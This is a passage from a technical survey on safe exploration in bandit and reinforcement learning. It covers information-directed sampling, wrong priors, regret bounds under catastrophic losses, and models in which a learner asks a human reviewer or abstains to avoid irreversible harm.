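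Grant and Leslie therefore recommend minimising Δ² − λg, where λ is now an adjustable weight on information. With λ = 0.87, this rule also runs the fully informative test 60% of the time, but it never runs the test that is a tenth as informative. Skipping the weaker test makes sense if a more informative apple may come along later. If every round offers only the weaker test, however, the learner never tests and loses 0.3 per patient indefinitely, so the designer has to choose λ with care.

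### Paying to ask a human

A learner may also need to give up reward to find out what people want. *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) calls this a bandit alignment problem. The learner chooses among N options without knowing their effects or a human's preferences about those effects. The human only answers questions, unlike the mentors in a later section, who can prevent catastrophes.

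Each option produces an outcome of 0 or 1, with an unknown probability φ of a 1. The human's preference for a 1 over a 0 is an unknown number θ between 0 and 1, which differs from option to option. The expected reward is

φθ + (1 − φ)(1 − θ),

which is high if the likely outcome is also the one the human prefers. If an option produces a 1 in 90% of cases, its expected reward is 0.82 when θ = 0.9 and 0.18 when θ = 0.1. The learner sees the outcomes but never the rewards. It can ask the human about an option and receive a yes with probability θ, but each query has a reward of −1. Under the prior, all the values of φ and θ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

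Thompson sampling never selects a query, because a query is always worse than every option. Without queries, the learner's average estimate of each θ stays at 0.5, so every option has an expected reward of 0.5, however well the learner knows its effects. With 16 options, the best one earns about 0.80 on average, so Thompson sampling loses about 0.30 per round, or roughly 3,000 over 10,000 rounds.

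Jeon and Van Roy also analyse a learner that explores for τ rounds, taking the most informative action regardless of cost, and then always takes the action that looks best. They compare this to AI companies' common practice of collecting human feedback before releasing a model. However long the exploration phase is, the learner may end it with the wrong action looking best and never correct the mistake. Asking the human at regular intervals doesn't solve the problem either, because the cost of the queries then grows linearly, so a good learner has to keep asking, but less and less often.

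In the table, A is the number of options and queries together, which is 2N.

| Learner | Regret after T rounds |
|---|---|
| Explore, then exploit | At least of order A + T |
| Thompson sampling | At least of order T |
| Information-directed sampling | At most √(33 ln(4T)) × A^(3/4) × T^(3/4) |

Only information-directed sampling has an average loss per round that shrinks towards zero. But its bound is nearly uninformative for runs of realistic length. With 16 options, the bound falls below the maximum possible regret only after about a billion rounds.

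The result for explore-then-exploit also depends on keeping τ fixed while T grows. A learner that knows T in advance can explore longer when the run is longer. If τ is proportional to T^(2/3), the trade-off from the testing example gives regret of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. This grows more slowly than the T^(3/4) rate that Jeon and Van Roy prove for information-directed sampling.

They tested information-directed sampling against two explore-then-exploit learners, with τ = 3,200 and τ = 16,000, on ten random problems with 16 options. They did not run Thompson sampling. Even after 100 or 500 trials of every action, the explore-then-exploit learners failed to find the best option in a significant number of cases, and their regret kept growing linearly. Exploration also added a lot of regret because half of the actions are queries. By the averages above, the two exploration phases added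 about 3,400 and 16,900.

The regret of information-directed sampling grew roughly as √T, and Jeon and Van Roy conjecture that its true rate is √(AT). This is compatible with a worst-case rate of T^(2/3), which arises when two options are almost equally good and only costly queries can show which is better. Such near-ties are rare under a uniform prior, so they add little to the average regret.

### Computation and dangerous tests

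Information-directed sampling needs much more computation than Thompson sampling, which only has to draw one environment from the posterior. Once the learner has the regret and information of each action, finding the best probabilities is fairly easy. Russo and Van Roy prove that it never has to randomise between more than two actions, so it can compare all the pairs. Calculating the regret and information is harder because it requires averaging over the whole posterior, and there is no efficient general method for this. In logistic apple tasting, even the posterior has no exact formula, so Grant and Leslie approximated it for both algorithms. The calculation also depends on the prior, although Neu and colleagues have constructed a version whose guarantees do not require the environment to come from a known prior.

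One shortcut replaces information with a variance that measures how much an action's expected reward depends on which action is best. In an ordinary bandit with ten actions and 1,000 rounds, this version had an average regret of 18.1, compared with 18.0 for the exact ratio and 28.1 for Thompson sampling. But the shortcut fails in the hospital example because the test has a reward of 0 whichever treatment is better, so its variance is zero and the learner never runs it.

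A more serious limit for safety is that information-directed sampling will choose a dangerous test if the expected information justifies it. Russo and Van Roy give an example with a safe option that always earns 0.5 and many candidates, only one of which earns 1. The learner can test half of the remaining candidates at once, but the first tests earn close to zero. With 1,024 candidates, finding the right one takes ten tests, which together earn about 9 less than the best option would have. The safe option would have earned 5 less over the same ten rounds, but information-directed sampling never uses it during the search. The search earns more overall if the run lasts longer than about 18 rounds, but a reward near zero could mean that someone is injured.

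Making the test more dangerous reduces how often the learner runs it, but never to zero. Suppose the test in the hospital example causes a loss of 100 instead of 0.8. The formula then gives a probability of 0.3% per patient. With only 100 patients, never testing would lose 30 on average, yet the learner has a 26% chance of running the test at least once. Thompson sampling would never run it, which made it lose 3,000 earlier but would protect the patient here. To rule out such tests, the designer has to add a separate limit on harm, because under the ratio enough information can justify any loss.

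## The known-prior assumption

Thompson sampling and information-directed sampling both use the learner's prior to choose actions. The Bayesian regret bounds in the previous sections assume that this prior is correct, meaning that the environment is drawn from it.

### Where the proofs use the assumption

The known-prior assumption requires the learner to assign each possible environment the correct probability and to know how likely each result is in each environment. Bayes' rule then gives the correct posterior. Russo and Van Roy allow any prior, but the regret in their theorem is averaged over that same prior.

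Their bound on the information ratio requires Thompson sampling to choose each action with the correct posterior probability that it is the best. Write p(a) for this probability and q(a) for the one that the learner calculates from a wrong prior, which is how often it actually chooses a. Let m(a) be the expected reward of a under the correct posterior. With δ and D as in the earlier proof, the expected regret and information in a round are

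Δ = Σ_a p(a) δ(a,a) + Σ_a [p(a) − q(a)] m(a)

g = Σ_a Σ_b q(a) p(b) D(a,b).

If q equals p, the second sum in Δ disappears and the ratio is at most K/2, as before. Otherwise, the regret can include an extra loss that provides no extra information. An action the learner rarely chooses also adds almost nothing to g, even if it is probably the best.

In the example of two treatments that help 80% and 20% of patients, a learner might start out certain that treatment 1 is better when it is actually worse. A few dozen results would show the mistake to anyone with an open mind, but this learner continues to give treatment 1 and loses 0.6 per patient. After those results, almost nothing is left to learn about which treatment is better, so g is close to zero and the ratio grows without limit.

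The claim that uncertainty falls on average also depends on the prior being correct. In the earlier 80–20 example, suppose the learner gives the action a 10% probability of being unsafe. If that figure is right, one trial lowers the learner's entropy from 0.325 to an average of 0.252 nats. If half of such actions are unsafe, the same trial raises it to an average of 0.371 nats.

### Rare dangers and wrong probabilities

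Suppose a new treatment yields 0.1 more than the standard one but may cause a harm of 1,000, far outside the range of rewards used so far. If the learner assigns this harm a probability of one in a million, the harm adds 0.001 to the expected loss, and the treatment looks worthwhile. If the true probability is 1%, the harm adds 10, a hundred times the benefit.

An average can also hide the danger when the prior is correct. If the true probability of the harmful environment is one in a million, the expected loss is 0.001, but the loss in that environment is still 1,000. Changing the prior would not help, because the problem is using an average to measure safety.

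Evidence can sometimes correct a wrong prior before harm occurs. Raising the probability of danger from one in a million to 1% takes 9.2 nats of evidence. The blood test from an earlier section provides about that much after 18 patients if the treatment is unsafe. Without such a warning sign, the first strong evidence may be the harm itself. If the prior gives the danger a probability of exactly zero, Bayes' rule can never raise it.

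For some learners, the true prior is a measurable frequency. For a news website that recommends articles to thousands of new users, the prior describes how their tastes vary, and the website can estimate it from earlier users. Such estimates work poorly for rare dangers, since one would have to observe about three million environments without a disaster to be 95% confident that disasters occur in fewer than one in a million. A system deployed only once, in a new kind of environment, has no such frequency to check its prior against.

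### How much reward a wrong prior can lose

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compare Thompson sampling with the correct prior to Thompson sampling with a wrong one. They measure the error by the total-variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. Over T rounds, the expected rewards of the two versions differ by at most

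2 × T² × TV × B,

where B is the largest possible difference between the mean rewards of two actions in the same environment.

The proof compares the two versions in the same environment, using the same random draws as far as possible. The probability that their runs ever differ is at most 2T × TV. Runs that differ can be up to B apart in each of the T rounds, so the bound has a second factor of T.

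If one prior gives a danger a probability of 1%, the other gives it one in a million, and they otherwise agree, the distance between them is about 0.01. With B = 1 and ten rounds, using the wrong prior loses at most 2 out of a possible 10. With B = 1,000, the limit is 2,000 out of 10,000. In both cases, the bound reaches the maximum possible loss at 50 rounds and is useless from then on. For 10,000 patients, the bound is informative only if the distance is below 0.00005.

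B is determined by the true prior, so a designer who has overlooked a catastrophic outcome will underestimate B and calculate a limit that is too low. Simchowitz and colleagues give a second bound for mean rewards without a fixed range, provided that extreme values are sufficiently improbable. This bound replaces B with a typical range that also grows slowly with the number of actions.

The factor T² is unavoidable in general. For some pairs of priors, a learner using the wrong one loses about T² × TV / 2, a quarter of the upper limit when B = 1. But these examples have far more actions than rounds, so the learner cannot try every action once. With ten treatments and 10,000 patients, the learner has much more time to correct its prior, and the loss may be much smaller.

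Some algorithms are more sensitive to a wrong prior than others. If a rule always picks a certain action when the prior gives that action any chance of being the best, a tiny change in the prior can change every choice. Thompson sampling is more stable, because a small change in the posterior changes its choice probabilities by at most the same amount. A version that draws k environments from the posterior and takes the action with the highest reward in any of them can lose up to k times as much from a wrong prior.

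Given enough time, many learners need only a "grain of truth", meaning a prior that gives the true environment some positive probability, but the time needed may be extremely long. As noted earlier, the regret in an environment with prior probability r is at most the Bayesian regret bound divided by r. For ten treatments that are equally likely to be the best, the resulting bound is √(11.5T)/r after T rounds. It falls below the maximum possible regret after 115,000 rounds if r is 1%, and after about 12 trillion rounds if r is one in a million.

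### Wrong priors that do little damage

A prior can be very inaccurate and still work well. *Gaussian Imagination in Bandit Learning* (Liu, Devraj and colleagues, 2022) studies learners that treat yes-or-no outcomes as normally distributed (Gaussian) and use a normal prior for each action's mean reward. This makes the posterior easy to calculate, but both the assumed outcome distribution and the prior are wrong.

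They prove that the regret is at most the usual information-theoretic bound for the imagined environment plus

γ × √(2 × KL(true prior, imagined prior) × T),

where γ is the highest mean reward that the learner could ever come to expect from an action. The extra loss grows only as √T, so the extra loss per round shrinks towards zero.

The main condition is optimism, which means that on average, given the real results, the learner must expect the best action to earn at least as much as it really does. A wide enough prior can ensure this. Suppose each of ten treatments has a success rate drawn from a Beta(2,2) distribution, which is symmetric around 0.5. The condition holds if the learner's prior for each rate has mean 0.5 and variance 0.75, and the learner assumes that single outcomes have variance 3, although the true variance of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 0.25.

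Such a prior puts 56% of its probability on impossible success rates, below 0 or above 1, so Simchowitz and colleagues' bound is useless from the first round. Liu and colleagues' bound is about 6,280 over 10,000 patients, and the wrong prior accounts for only 860 of that. The bound is still 0.63 per patient, but it falls to 0.08 per patient over a million patients.

This prior does little damage because it overstates the learner's uncertainty, so the learner keeps trying actions it might have abandoned too early under a more confident prior. With normal distributions, the uncertainty about an action shrinks with every trial, whatever the result, so exploration still ends.

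This remedy is a safety risk because an optimistic learner avoids missing a good action by trying more actions. The extra trials are acceptable here because a single trial can lose at most 1. If one of the actions is deadly, however, the learner needs a prior that is pessimistic about that action.

### When every model is wrong

A learner can also have the wrong model of each environment. If its model leaves out the interaction between two drugs, for example, it may have no hypothesis that describes the real patients. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) derives the long-run behavior of Thompson sampling when it chooses between two actions using two misspecified models.

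The posterior moves towards whichever model better predicts the results the learner sees, which depend on the treatments it chooses. In the following two examples, results are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, model A recommends treatment 1, and model B recommends treatment 2.

| | Mean reward of treatment 1 | Mean reward of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First example: model A | 0.6 | 0.4 |
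| First example: model B | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| First example: truth | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Second example: model A | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Second example: model B | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Second example: truth | 0.55 | 0.3 |

In the first example, following either model's recommendation produces evidence for that model. Results from treatment 1 average 0.7, which is closer to model A's prediction, while results from treatment 2 support model B. The learner eventually becomes certain of one model, and early chance results help determine which. If it settles on model B, it gives treatment 2 permanently and loses 0.2 per patient, or 2,000 for every 10,000 patients. Model B is wrong only about treatment 1, which the learner no longer uses, so it gets no data that would correct the error.

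In the second example, when the learner believes model A, it gives treatment 1, whose results are closer to what model B predicts. As its belief shifts to model B, it switches to treatment 2, whose results favour model A, so the posterior never settles. In the long run the evidence for the two models must balance, which happens when a quarter of patients receive treatment 2. The learner therefore loses 0.0625 per patient indefinitely.

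If both treatments produce evidence for the same model, the learner settles on that model, and it does well only if the better treatment is also better under that model. Dai and colleagues also consider longer lists of models. Under certain symmetry conditions, as the list grows, the learner becomes less likely to switch among all the models and more often ends up with one or a few.

One application of the theory is to a firm that is unsure how high demand is and is wrong about how strongly customers react to price. If the firm overestimates this reaction, it settles on one price, which may be wrong, and if it underestimates the reaction, it may switch between a high and a low price forever. More data does not solve the problem in either case, because none of the models the firm considers is correct.

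### Minimax duality

One reply is to look for bounds that hold for every prior. Russo and Van Roy's bound has this form if we replace the entropy of the best action with its maximum, which is ln K for K actions. The learner still has to know the true prior, but such a bound can lead to a guarantee for a learner that knows no prior.

Minimax duality means that the lowest achievable worst-case regret equals the Bayesian regret under the least favourable prior. The first is the learner's best result in a game where the learner chooses a policy and an opponent then chooses the environment. The second is the result when the opponent first announces a prior and the learner then picks the best policy for it. A Bayesian bound that holds for every prior therefore implies that some policy achieves the same bound in every environment.

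Suppose there is only one round and there are two treatments. In one environment the first treatment earns 1 and the second earns 0, and in the other environment the rewards are swapped. Choosing at random has an expected regret of 0.5 in both environments. The least favourable prior gives each environment a probability of one half, and every policy then has a Bayesian regret of 0.5.

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) proves duality for any problem with finitely many actions and losses between 0 and 1, whatever the feedback. The result holds even if the actions' effects change from round to round, with regret measured against the best single action over the whole run. For ten treatments and 10,000 patients, Russo and Van Roy's argument then bounds worst-case regret by 339, which is also its bound on Bayesian regret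 when all ten treatments are equally likely to be the best.

Lattimore and Szepesvári also prove a bound of √(2KT) by measuring changes in the posterior with a different function. This bound is 447 in the example, but it is the lower of the two when there are 55 or more actions.

In *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality*, Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues (2024) extend duality to MDPs with a fixed number of steps. This extension requires bounded regret and either finitely many states, actions and environments or regret that varies continuously over a compact set of environments. They then bound worst-case regret by maximizing a Bayesian bound over all priors.

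The argument loses the benefit of an informative prior, which lowered the bound from 339 to 158 in an earlier example. It also proves that a good policy exists without showing how to find it. In the one-round game, always choosing treatment 1 is one of the best policies for the least favourable prior, but its regret is 1 if treatment 2 is the good one. So knowing the least favourable prior is not enough to find a policy that is safe against both environments.

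*Mirror Descent and the Information Ratio* (2020) fills this second gap for many bandit problems. Mirror descent assigns each action a probability and gradually shifts probability towards actions with lower estimated losses, without using a prior. With suitable estimates and enough exploration, it achieves the same worst-case bounds as the Bayesian argument.

A worst-case guarantee can also require more dangerous exploration. Suppose earlier evidence gives a treatment a 99% chance of being harmful and a 1% chance of being the best. A Bayesian learner may decide never to use it. But a learner that must have low regret in every possible environment has to try it, unless it already knows for certain that the environment where the treatment is best can be ruled out.

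### Confidence sets in place of a prior

A frequentist guarantee applies to a fixed, unknown environment, so it does not average over a prior. Some versions of Thompson sampling have such a guarantee. For example, Russo and Van Roy cite a proof that, for yes-or-no rewards, Thompson sampling with an independent uniform prior for each action has a worst-case regret of order √(KT ln T). The algorithm still uses a prior, but the guarantee holds whether or not that prior is correct. However, the uniform prior leaves out any more specific knowledge the learner had at the start.

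*Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise* (Kirschner, 2018) does the same for information-directed sampling. The learner maintains a confidence set, a set of environments that very probably includes the true one. It calculates how much each action could plausibly lose in any of them, and chooses its action probabilities by comparing this loss with the information it expects to gain. It also accounts for differences in noise between actions, so it can favor a trial whose result is easier to interpret.

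The resulting bound has almost the same form as the Bayesian one. Regret is at most the square root of the product of the average ratio, the total information and T, plus any amount by which the learner has underestimated its losses. If the confidence sets are valid, this last term does not increase the bound. In his thesis *Information-Directed Sampling* (2021), Kirschner also proves a bound that holds with high probability for a single run, not just on average.

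Confidence sets also require assumptions, and the thesis analyzes only rewards that are linear in known features, with noise that rarely takes extreme values. Other kinds of data need their own confidence sets, and it is less clear how to measure information for them. The sets are often wider than necessary, and without tuning, the method sometimes performs worse than Thompson sampling or the Bayesian version. How well the Bayesian version performs with a wrong prior was still an open problem when Kirschner wrote.

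### When the prior includes traps

None of these replies helps if the learner has to risk a trap before it can learn anything. In the earlier two-state example, where one of two treatments permanently closes the trial, choosing at random gives an expected regret of 4,000 over 10,000 rounds in both environments. By duality, no policy has a lower worst-case regret. Kosoy's no-traps conditions exclude such cases. If the prior includes them, there may be no policy that does well in every environment, so the learner has to choose which environments to do well in.

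The choice depends on what the learner can safely find out. Suppose the learner can first run a harmless scan, which takes one round and earns nothing. The prior contains four hypotheses, and in each, one treatment earns 0.8 per round while the other ends the trial.

| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Scan result | Right treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Positive | 1 |
| B | 35% | Negative | 2 |
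| C | 15% | Positive | 2 |
| D | 10% | Negative | 1 |

If A and B were the only possibilities, the trap would cause no difficulty. The learner could run the scan, lose 0.8 and then choose correctly for the rest of the trial. But the scan cannot distinguish A from C or B from D. A policy that always does well in A must give treatment 1 after a positive scan, and that treatment closes the trial in C.

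The most probable set of hypotheses that one policy can handle is A and B, which have a total probability of 75%. That policy loses 0.8 in A or B and 8,000 in C or D, so its expected regret is about 2,000. Thompson sampling skips the scan, as it skipped the hospital's test, so it closes the trial half the time and has an expected regret of 4,000.

With four hypotheses, we can compare all the policies by hand. For larger problems, Russo and Van Roy note that dynamic programming could in principle find the policy with the best average result, but that the calculation is intractable in most practical cases. A designer may therefore have to settle for a set of hypotheses that a simpler policy can handle, and accept that the learner may fail under other hypotheses.

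The most probable set is not always the best choice. Suppose giving treatment 1 under C also injures patients, so that the loss from that mistake is 80,000 instead of 8,000. After a positive scan, this mistake adds 0.15 × 80,000 = 12,000 to the expected loss of giving treatment 1, while giving treatment 2 adds 0.40 × 8,000 = 3,200. The policy with the lowest expected loss now gives treatment 2, which is the wrong treatment under A, even though A is the most probable hypothesis.

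A wrong prior can make the learner give up on the wrong hypothesis. Suppose that in the original version, with equal losses, the true probabilities of A and C are swapped. The policy that handles A and B then has an expected regret of about 4,000, while one that handles B and C would have 2,000. The scan gives the same result under A and C, so the learner discovers its mistake only when treatment 1 closes the trial.

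## The bounded-loss assumption and catastrophic losses

Most of the regret bounds so far assume a known prior and rewards that lie within a range of 1. The bounds weaken in proportion to a wider range, and they guarantee nothing if expected losses have no limit.

### How the range of rewards enters the bound

Russo and Van Roy need the range of 1 only for Pinsker's inequality. If the range is B instead, learning that action b is best can change the mean reward of a by up to B√(D(a,b)/2). The ceiling on the information ratio then rises from K/2 to B²K/2, and the theorem becomes

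Bayesian regret ≤ B × √(K × H(A*) × T / 2).

For ten equally likely treatments and 10,000 patients, the bound was 339. Suppose that a death counts as a loss of one million, while all other rewards still lie between 0 and 1. With B = 1,000,000, the bound is 339 million, or 33,900 per patient. The per-patient bound falls below 1 only after about 1.15 × 10¹³ patients. A health service that treated a million people a day would need more than 31,000 years to treat that many, and the bound would still allow 11.5 million deaths by then.

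No proof can remove the factor B for every prior, because multiplying all rewards by B multiplies every regret by B, and therefore also the lower bound of √(KT)/20 that Russo and Van Roy cite. For some priors, then, every learner needs at least 25 billion rounds to bring its average regret below 1. In these problems, the reward varies by up to a million from patient to patient, while the treatments' mean rewards differ by a tiny fraction of that.

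### Noise without a fixed range

An appendix to Russo and Van Roy's paper replaces the fixed range with a weaker condition. A random quantity with mean zero is σ-sub-Gaussian if

E[exp(λX)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ,

which means, roughly, that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If each reward's deviation from its expected value meets this condition given the history, the information ratio is at most 2Kσ². A reward with range B always meets it with σ = B/2, which gives B²K/2 again.

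Individual rewards can now be arbitrarily low, but σ has to cover the learner's uncertainty about the mean reward as well as the noise. In one of the two cases Russo and Van Roy give where the condition holds, all mean rewards lie in an interval of width C and the noise is σ₀-sub-Gaussian, so σ = √(C² + σ₀²). If some treatment might lose a million on average, C is at least a million and the bound is no better than before.

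The other case has a normal prior and normal noise, so the mean has no strict limit. But with σ = 1, the chance of a reward at least 10 below its expected value is less than 1 in 10²³, so the prior practically rules out catastrophes. For a loss of at least a million to have even a one-in-a-million probability, σ has to be about 210,000.

The condition leads to weak guarantees when large losses are rare. Suppose each treatment either earns 0 or loses a million, and the learner knows that the probability of the loss never exceeds one in a million. The standard deviation of the reward is then at most 1,000, but the smallest σ that satisfies the condition in every permitted case is about 190,000. For ten treatments, the theorem guarantees an average regret below 1 only after about 1.7 trillion patients, even though the expected loss per patient is at most 1 under any treatment.

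*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) extends the theorem to environments where the best action changes over time, and its bound for Thompson sampling still grows with σ.

In heavy-tailed bandits, extreme rewards can be much more common than under a normal distribution. Liaw and Plaut point out that a learner can still explore such a bandit without regard to risk if every action's expected reward is bounded. For example, a treatment's loss might exceed x in a fraction 1/x² of patients, for every x above 1. The losses have no upper limit and their variance is infinite, but they average 2, so a single trial adds only a finite amount to the expected regret. If the fraction is 1/x instead, the average loss is infinite, and a single trial makes the expected regret infinite.

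### Does low regret already imply safety?

One could argue that safe exploration needs no theory of its own, and that the whole task is to design learners with low regret. If the reward penalizes catastrophes heavily enough, a learner with low regret must avoid them while still gathering the information it needs.

This works as a definition. Suppose again that a death subtracts a million from the reward, and that the best treatment never kills anyone. A dangerous treatment may earn up to 1 more per patient in ordinary rewards than the best treatment, so an expected regret of R over 10,000 patients means at most (R + 10,000)/1,000,000 deaths on average. If R is below 10,000, the chance of any death is at most 2%.

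The available bounds are far higher than that. The theorem allows a regret of 339 million, and therefore about 339 deaths. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the bound grows with it. If a death counts as a loss of a billion, the bound is a thousand times higher and still allows 339 deaths. Even for a single patient it allows 3.4 deaths, so it gives no information about whether that patient will survive.

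With a finite penalty, the learner will also accept a higher risk of death if the added reward is large enough. If the penalty is a million, it will prefer a treatment that gives 0.5 more reward per patient as long as the treatment adds less than one death per two million patients. An infinite penalty would rule out such trades, but it would also give every action that might kill someone an expected reward of minus infinity. A learner that could not completely rule out a death under any action would then have no way to choose between its actions.

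### Measuring catastrophes separately

Some AI alignment researchers have proposed a definition that measures catastrophes separately from reward. The learner acts in a series of episodes, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and fails outright if it ever causes a catastrophe. Its performance has two measures, the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if there is none. The aim is to do as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

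The learner finds out what is catastrophic from an oracle, such as a human reviewer. During training it can show the oracle any sequence of observations and actions, including imaginary ones. It cannot consult the oracle while acting, because there may be no time to wait for an answer.

With unlimited queries and computing power, the learner could avoid catastrophes by simulating its current policy in every possible environment before each episode and asking the oracle about the results. Whenever the oracle found a catastrophe, the learner would add that case to its training data with a reward of −1 and start the search again. A competent learner would need only a limited number of these corrections, but there are far too many environments to search. If a patient makes 20 visits and has one of five conditions at each, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences of conditions.

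Adversarial training replaces the full search with a second program that is rewarded for finding situations in which the learner causes a catastrophe. Once the second program repeatedly fails to find one, the learner starts the real episode. This is practical, but the learner may still cause a catastrophe in a situation that the second program missed.

The definition also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophes whatever the environment does. That would be false if the oracle judged only outcomes, since some patients die under any treatment. An episode therefore counts as catastrophic only if the learner made a terrible decision in response to plausible observations. The oracle has to recognise such decisions, which becomes harder if the learner is more capable than the oracle.

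### Bandit models with harmless exploration

Two bandit models derive bounds from the same idea. Both put catastrophes back into the payoff but let the learner explore without doing harm, for instance in a simulation or by asking overseers to evaluate an action it never takes. They also assume that at least one action carries no risk of catastrophe.

Write R for an action's reward, which lies between 0 and b, and C for its probability of causing a catastrophe. The payoff is

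M = R − C/τ,

where τ is the risk tolerance. If τ is one in a million, a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe cancels one unit of reward. The payoff can be as low as −1/τ, so a standard algorithm that finds an action within ε of the best, with an error probability of at most δ, needs on the order of

K × (b + 1/τ)² × ln(1/δ) / ε²

trials. For K = 10, b = 1, τ = 10⁻⁶, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 3 × 10¹⁵.

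In the first model, the learner explores for as long as it needs and then deploys a single action. To save trials, it tests each treatment on patients whom that treatment is likely to harm. These patients come from a guess q̂ at the distribution of patients among the treatment's catastrophes. The guess may be wrong, but it must not understate the probability of any kind of patient by more than a factor a. The learner also caps the penalty, so each trial has the surrogate payoff

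S = R(x) − min[a(b + ε), p(x′)C(x′) / (q̂(x′)τ)].

Here x is an ordinary patient drawn from the known distribution p, and x′ is a patient drawn from q̂. Dividing by q̂ corrects for testing high-risk patients more often than they occur.

The learner can still identify dangerous treatments when the penalty is capped. If a treatment's overall risk is at least τ(b + ε), its average capped penalty is at least b + ε, so its average payoff is at most −ε. The safe action's average payoff is never below zero, so the learner cannot mistake the dangerous treatment for one within ε of the best. The penalty never reaches the cap for less risky treatments.

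The number of trials is now of order K × (b + a(b + ε))² × ln(1/δ)/ε². With a = 10, this is about 430,000, seven billion times fewer than before. Most of that saving comes from comparing against a poor baseline. By the earlier calculation for one-in-a-million risks, checking each treatment directly takes about three million trials without a catastrophe, or 30 million for all ten. That is only about 70 times as many as are needed with the surrogate. This remaining advantage comes entirely from the guess about who is at risk. If a rare allergy makes a treatment deadly and the guess leaves out patients with that allergy, the guarantee no longer holds.

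The second model has no separate exploration phase, and an opponent can change the rewards (now between 0 and 1) and the risks in every round. After choosing an action, the learner either explores or deploys. If it explores, it sees the action's reward and risk but earns nothing and does no harm. If it deploys, it receives the payoff but doesn't see it. A doctor might explore, for example, by sending a treatment plan to an expert panel instead of carrying it out.

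The learner again caps the penalty, this time at a number z:

S = R − min(C/τ, z).

The ideal probability of exploring is min(C/(zτ), 1), so the learner should always explore if C/τ is above the cap z. The learner doesn't know this probability but receives an estimate that is never too low. Over the whole run, the estimates must sum to at most H times the sum of the ideal probabilities. Since the learner never deploys an action whose penalty exceeds z, the cap has no effect in rounds where it deploys an action.

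The learner chooses actions with Exp3, a standard algorithm for bandits in which an opponent sets the rewards. The learner explores with at least a small probability γ in every round, even if the action looks safe. Exp3 can use only the exploration rounds, so the learner divides each observed payoff by the probability of exploring. This keeps the average correct but widens the range to between −z/γ and 1/γ. Exp3's regret is proportional to the range, so for a fixed number of actions it is of order (z/γ)√T.

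We can also bound the number of exploration rounds. The safe action's total payoff is never negative, so the learner's total capped penalty is at most T plus its regret. The penalty in a round is z times the ideal probability of exploring, so these probabilities add up to roughly T/z. The learner therefore explores in about HT/z + γT rounds, allowing for the overestimates and the minimum rate γ. Choosing z = T^(1/6) and γ = T^(−1/6) makes both the regret and the number of exploration rounds of order T^(5/6).

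The bounds do not depend on the risk tolerance τ, so they are the same whether τ is one in a thousand or 10⁻²⁰. Applying Exp3 directly to M would make the regret bound proportional to 1/τ. But T^(5/6) is a slow rate. A learner that always explores loses at most T, and with ten actions, 95% confidence and perfect estimates (H = 1), the regret bound falls below T only after about 100 million rounds. The published proof also assumes that Exp3's guarantee holds in every run, when it holds only on average, so the high-probability claim needs a stronger version of Exp3. A rate of T^(2/3), as in the "hard" class of partial monitoring, may be possible.

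Both models require outside knowledge about what is dangerous. The first needs a good guess at which patients a treatment will harm, and the second needs a warning about every dangerous action before the learner deploys it. In both models, a learner with this knowledge can keep its regret from growing with the size of a catastrophe.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

A learner with neither such warnings nor a harmless way to explore faces the "Heaven or Hell" problem described earlier. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) sets the original version in an MDP where one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever.

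In Liaw and Plaut's bandit version, suppose one action earns M and the other earns −M, with even odds on which is which. The learner's first choice always has an expected regret of M and reveals all 0.693 nats of information about which action is better. The information ratio is therefore M²/0.693, so no finite bound holds for every M.

To avoid the problem without relying on a mentor, Liaw and Plaut assume that the learner can always do nothing and incur no loss, and that similar situations have similar rewards.

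### Why caution is necessary and when it fails

In each round of Liaw and Plaut's model, the learner sees an input x, which is a list of n numbers, and then commits or abstains. Suppose a hospital has a treatment that works well for typical patients, and the n numbers measure how a new patient differs from them. A typical patient is at the origin, and a patient's distance from it, ‖x‖, measures how unusual they are. Abstaining always earns 0, and the learner doesn't find out what the treatment would have done.

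The mean reward for committing is positive at the origin and at most 1 everywhere, but it has no lower limit. It is L-Lipschitz, so it changes by at most L per unit of distance. With L = 1, a patient at distance 5 from the origin can lose at most 5 on average, while one at distance 1,000 could lose almost 1,000. Each observed reward includes sub-Gaussian noise. Regret is measured against a learner that makes the better of the two choices for every patient.

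Liaw and Plaut first prove that a learner has to take the distance into account. Suppose the patients are independent draws from a distribution whose average distance is infinite, and the reward for committing is 1 − L‖x‖. If the learner always commits in the first round, its expected regret is at least

E[0 − (1 − L‖x‖)] = L × E[‖x‖] − 1 = ∞.

The average distance can be infinite even when most patients are typical. Under the Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed example, half of patients are within distance 1 and only about one in 1,600 is beyond 1,000. But patients between 10 and 100 add about 1.5 to the average distance, and each further tenfold range adds about the same amount, so the average is infinite.

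Waiting for a fixed number of rounds doesn't help, because the learner gets no information about the reward when it abstains. The same proof covers learners that commit with some fixed probability regardless of the input, so it applies to standard bandit algorithms, which begin by trying every action.

Their other impossibility theorem shows that caution is sometimes not enough. Suppose there are T rounds and every patient x is at distance ‖x‖ = T. With equal probability, the treatment earns either 1 for everyone or 1 − L‖x‖, which is 1 − LT for these patients. Until the learner commits, it sees only abstentions, which look the same in both cases, so the probability q that it ever commits is the same in both.

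If the learner commits at least once, there is an even chance that the treatment is harmful and that the first commitment loses LT − 1. If it never commits, there is an even chance that the treatment is good and that it misses a reward of 1 in every round. Its expected regret is therefore at least

q × (LT − 1)/2 + (1 − q) × T/2,

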